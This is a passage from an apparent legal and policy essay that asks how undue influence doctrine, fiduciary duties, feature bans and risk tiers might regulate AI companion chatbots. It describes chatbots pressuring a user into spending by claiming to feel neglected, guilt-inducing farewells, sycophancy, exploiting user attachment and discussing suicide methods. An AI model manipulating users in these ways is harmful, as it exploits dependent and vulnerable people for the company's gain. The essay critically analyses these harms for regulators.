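In a few relationships, the claimant does not have to prove trust. Courts presume that a parent has influence over a child, a solicitor over a client and a doctor over a patient, and the other side cannot dispute this. They do not presume that anyone abused this influence, so the claimant must still point to a transaction that calls for an explanation. Lord Nicholls kept that condition because the law would look absurd if it treated every Christmas present from a child to a parent as suspect.

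Some of these people are also fiduciaries, who must act loyally towards the person relying on them throughout the relationship. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* quotes a court explaining that neither side may "take selfish advantage of his trust". A solicitor owes this loyalty whether the client is buying a house or getting divorced.

### Could the presumption apply to a chatbot?

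Suppose a widower talks to a companion app every night for a year. The app tells him that it feels neglected, and he spends £6,000 on virtual gifts for it. His messages could show that he had come to depend on the app, and £6,000 is more than ordinary enjoyment would explain. If a court applied *Etridge*, the company would have to produce evidence that he had decided freely. That seems fair, because the company has the logs and knows how it trained the chatbot to ask for gifts. The $19.99 a month that Replika used to charge for romantic features would probably need no explanation.

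A companion provider could not rely solely on a notice saying that its chatbot is a machine. In discussing independent advice, Lord Nicholls pointed out that someone may fully understand a large gift and still make it under undue influence. The same reasoning suggests that users may know they are talking to a machine and still be unduly influenced by it.

One obstacle is that courts generally apply the doctrine to influence between humans, and AI is not sentient (Paterson and Bant, 2026, *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*). A court might overcome this by treating the company as the influencer, since it designs the chatbot and receives the money. The other obstacle is that the doctrine undoes transactions. The widower could get his £6,000 back, but a woman who has lost touch with her friends has given the company nothing that a court could return. Adam Raine's parents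 also could not use the doctrine to get compensation for his death.

Legislators could write a new presumption for such harms. A user might have to show dependence on the chatbot and an injury that calls for an explanation, such as a suicide attempt after the chatbot had discussed methods. The provider would then have to produce its logs and safety tests to counter the inference that the chatbot contributed. The second requirement would matter as much as it does in *Etridge*, since without it any lonely user might have a claim. But a presumption cannot create evidence of causation, so the provider might have to pay for an injury that would have happened anyway.

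The doctrine also suggests a way to treat companions and general assistants differently. The law could presume that companion apps have influence over their users, as it presumes doctors have over their patients. ChatGPT would be more like a bank. The presumption would not normally cover it, but a particular user could prove that she had come to depend on it. No regulator would have to decide whether ChatGPT as a whole was a companion. However, the doctrine applies after someone has been hurt, and Lord Nicholls stressed that the overall burden of proof stays with the claimant. The presumption is therefore much weaker than a requirement to prove safety before launch.

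In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that American courts could impose fiduciary duties on companies that deploy AI without waiting for legislation. The duties would extend only to what the system took on, and companies could not remove them in the terms of service. An app that acted as a confidant would not be treated as the user's doctor, but its maker might have to stop using what she confided to sell her things. *AI Companions and Family Law* recommends family law as a model because it already deals with attachment and the vulnerability that attachment creates. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* describes legal scholar Huntington's argument that product liability should take account of the continuing emotional relationship between user and companion.

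### Thin evidence and broad rules

*AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*, from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that policymakers should better understand the benefits of AI companions before they address the harms. ITIF analyst Ambrose adds that research has clearly linked cigarettes to disease but does not support claims that chatbots do harm on a similar scale. She favors public funding for more research.

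The thin evidence counts heavily against Bernstein's proposal to require approval for every companion. She writes that companions actively accelerate the loneliness epidemic, but in the trials that randomly assigned how a chatbot behaved, a month of use had little or no average effect on loneliness. Thin evidence is a much weaker argument against reporting duties and independent tests, which would produce better evidence. Goutbeek accepts that policymakers are working from case reports, correlations and short experiments, and wants a testing body partly for that reason. He would also exempt studies of a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients from a European rule that holds back research. Under that rule, researchers may have to treat the chatbot as a medical device, although the same patients can use it at home without any such check.

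Ambrose also complains that the rules cover too much. In her reading, the original CHAT Act, a federal bill on AI companions, would have covered Amazon's Echo and Apple's Siri. She also expects vague duties of care to make companies so cautious that a teenager who asks about an eating disorder gets no useful answer, which is a real risk.

But Ambrose welcomes the revised CHAT Act 2.0, from July 2026, because it sorts chatbots into tiers. So her criticism of broad definitions applies most to a single open-ended duty for all chatbots, and is partly an argument for grading them by the relationships they form.

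### Adults who want the attachment

An adult who loves a chatbot may reasonably ask why a regulator should interfere. Many such people know exactly what the chatbot is. Fraser and colleagues themselves report that the stereotype of the socially deficient user has little support, and that chatbot companions often complement human relationships.

In *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) reply that a companion chatbot can gradually wear down users' ability to decide for themselves. They therefore propose building "protective friction" into these products. The argument goes too far if it means that nobody attached to a chatbot can choose freely, because friends and spouses also shape what people want.

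Undue influence law suggests a more modest approach. An adult may give away most of her money, and a court examines only how she came to want to. Similarly, regulators could leave adults free to have an AI partner but restrict what the company does to create or exploit the bond. They could ban guilt-inducing farewells and personality changes without notice and still respect that freedom. Clinical oversight of every companion, a Tier 3 duty in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, would infringe it by putting a clinician in charge of a relationship that the user may not regard as treatment.

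Bernstein adds that adults can only choose from what companies sell. If companies make money from engagement, one that makes its companion easier to leave loses users to competitors that don't, so safer products may disappear. Flourish, which let users leave without manipulating them, shows such products can exist, but a focus on well-being probably attracts different customers from Replika's. For adults, Bernstein would limit recalls to more extreme cases, such as chatbots that encourage suicide or induce psychosis.

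### Existing consumer and data law

A new risk class might add little but paperwork to existing law. EU law already prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices, and Italy used data protection law to fine Replika's maker. In the United States, *When AI causes harm* (Yahoudai and Washington-Rothbaum, 2026) describes how plaintiffs are using established negligence and product liability rules against AI developers.

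Existing law may well be enough when an app falsely claims to treat depression or collects data unlawfully. It does much less to make companies look for dependence before a user is hurt. The Italian fine, for instance, involved no finding on emotional harm. Goutbeek cites the European Commission's 2024 review, which found that EU consumer rules were not clear or effective enough against addictive design. ChatGPT's search function had 120.4 million average monthly users in the EU, enough for the Digital Services Act's strictest duties, but those duties would cover only the search function, not the conversations in which people confide.

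Goutbeek's comparison with social media also shows the limits of a new law. The Digital Services Act clearly covers social media platforms, yet addictive features remain, partly because regulators have to prove that a design poses a systemic risk. Regulators would have the same trouble enforcing a relational class if they could not see how companions behave in long private conversations.

### Harmful features or vulnerable users instead

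A legislator could ban specific features instead of creating a risk class. ITIF, which opposes most companion laws, accepts limits on reward systems that encourage people to spend more time with a chatbot. Such rules apply to any chatbot, so the law doesn't have to define a companion chatbot. Some of them, such as a ban on manipulative farewells, are also easy for a regulator to check.

Feature rules work best when the feature is easy to recognise. Sycophancy is hard to recognise, and Ambrose observes that one user may find a reply polite while another finds it sycophantic. Companies can also replace a banned feature with a different one. An app forbidden to plead with users as they leave could email them later, as Character.AI did when BEUC's tester stopped using the app. Some harm may also come from combining features that are harmless separately, such as memory, warmth and constant availability.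 A list of bans would miss this harm, but an assessment of the whole product might detect it.

Protecting vulnerable users has plenty of precedent. *Socio Digital Vulnerability* (2023) notes that the law adds safeguards when someone becomes vulnerable, such as extra diligence when a person changes a will late in life. This is practical for children, because companies can check age, but vulnerable adults are harder to identify. Fraser and colleagues argue that vulnerability depends on circumstances and relationships, and Teo and colleagues add that it can emerge during the relationship itself. A company would have to notice the change, and at ChatGPT's scale most of the people it flagged might not be vulnerable. Making the product safer for everyone avoids having to identify who is vulnerable, but people who were never at risk may lose some of the warmth they enjoyed.

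### Four systems under three versions

The table compares a separate class for services with significant potential to form relationships, a relational grade alongside the task tier, and a general duty of care towards users.

| | Separate class | Added relational grade | General duty to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion classifier | Outside; device rules still apply | High for task, Tier 0 for relationship | Adds little to device rules |
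| Applicant ranker | Outside; already high-risk in the EU | High for task, Tier 0 or 1 for relationship | Protects the recruiter, not the applicant |
| General assistant with memory | Depends on the trigger | Low for most tasks, probably Tier 2 for relationship | Applies from the first message |
| Companion app | Inside; checks before launch | Low for task, Tier 3 for relationship | Applies, but without a check before launch |
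| **What it catches** | Products built for attachment | Assistants with companion-like features | Bad advice and dependence on any chatbot |
| **What it misses** | Attachment to assistants, if declared purpose is the trigger | Persuasion by a chatbot that forms no bond | Harm that users cannot prove |

The general duty to act in users' best interests would do nothing for the woman whom the applicant ranker leaves off the shortlist, because the user is the recruiter. Legislators would have to extend the duty to everyone the system affects, or keep the task tiers as well. The duty might, however, cover doctors who lose skill by relying on AI during colonoscopies, a problem that neither a separate class nor a relational grade would address.

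The general assistant is the hardest case for all three. Putting all of ChatGPT in a high-risk class because some people confide in it would impose the same duties on a conversation about spreadsheets. A relational grade could be more precise if it applied to each mode rather than the whole product. ChatGPT already lets users choose between personalities, and OpenAI could offer a plain setting without memory in Tier 1 and a warmer one with memory in Tier 2. But people can also become attached to a plain assistant, and a user who confided in it every night would have only the Tier 1 protections.
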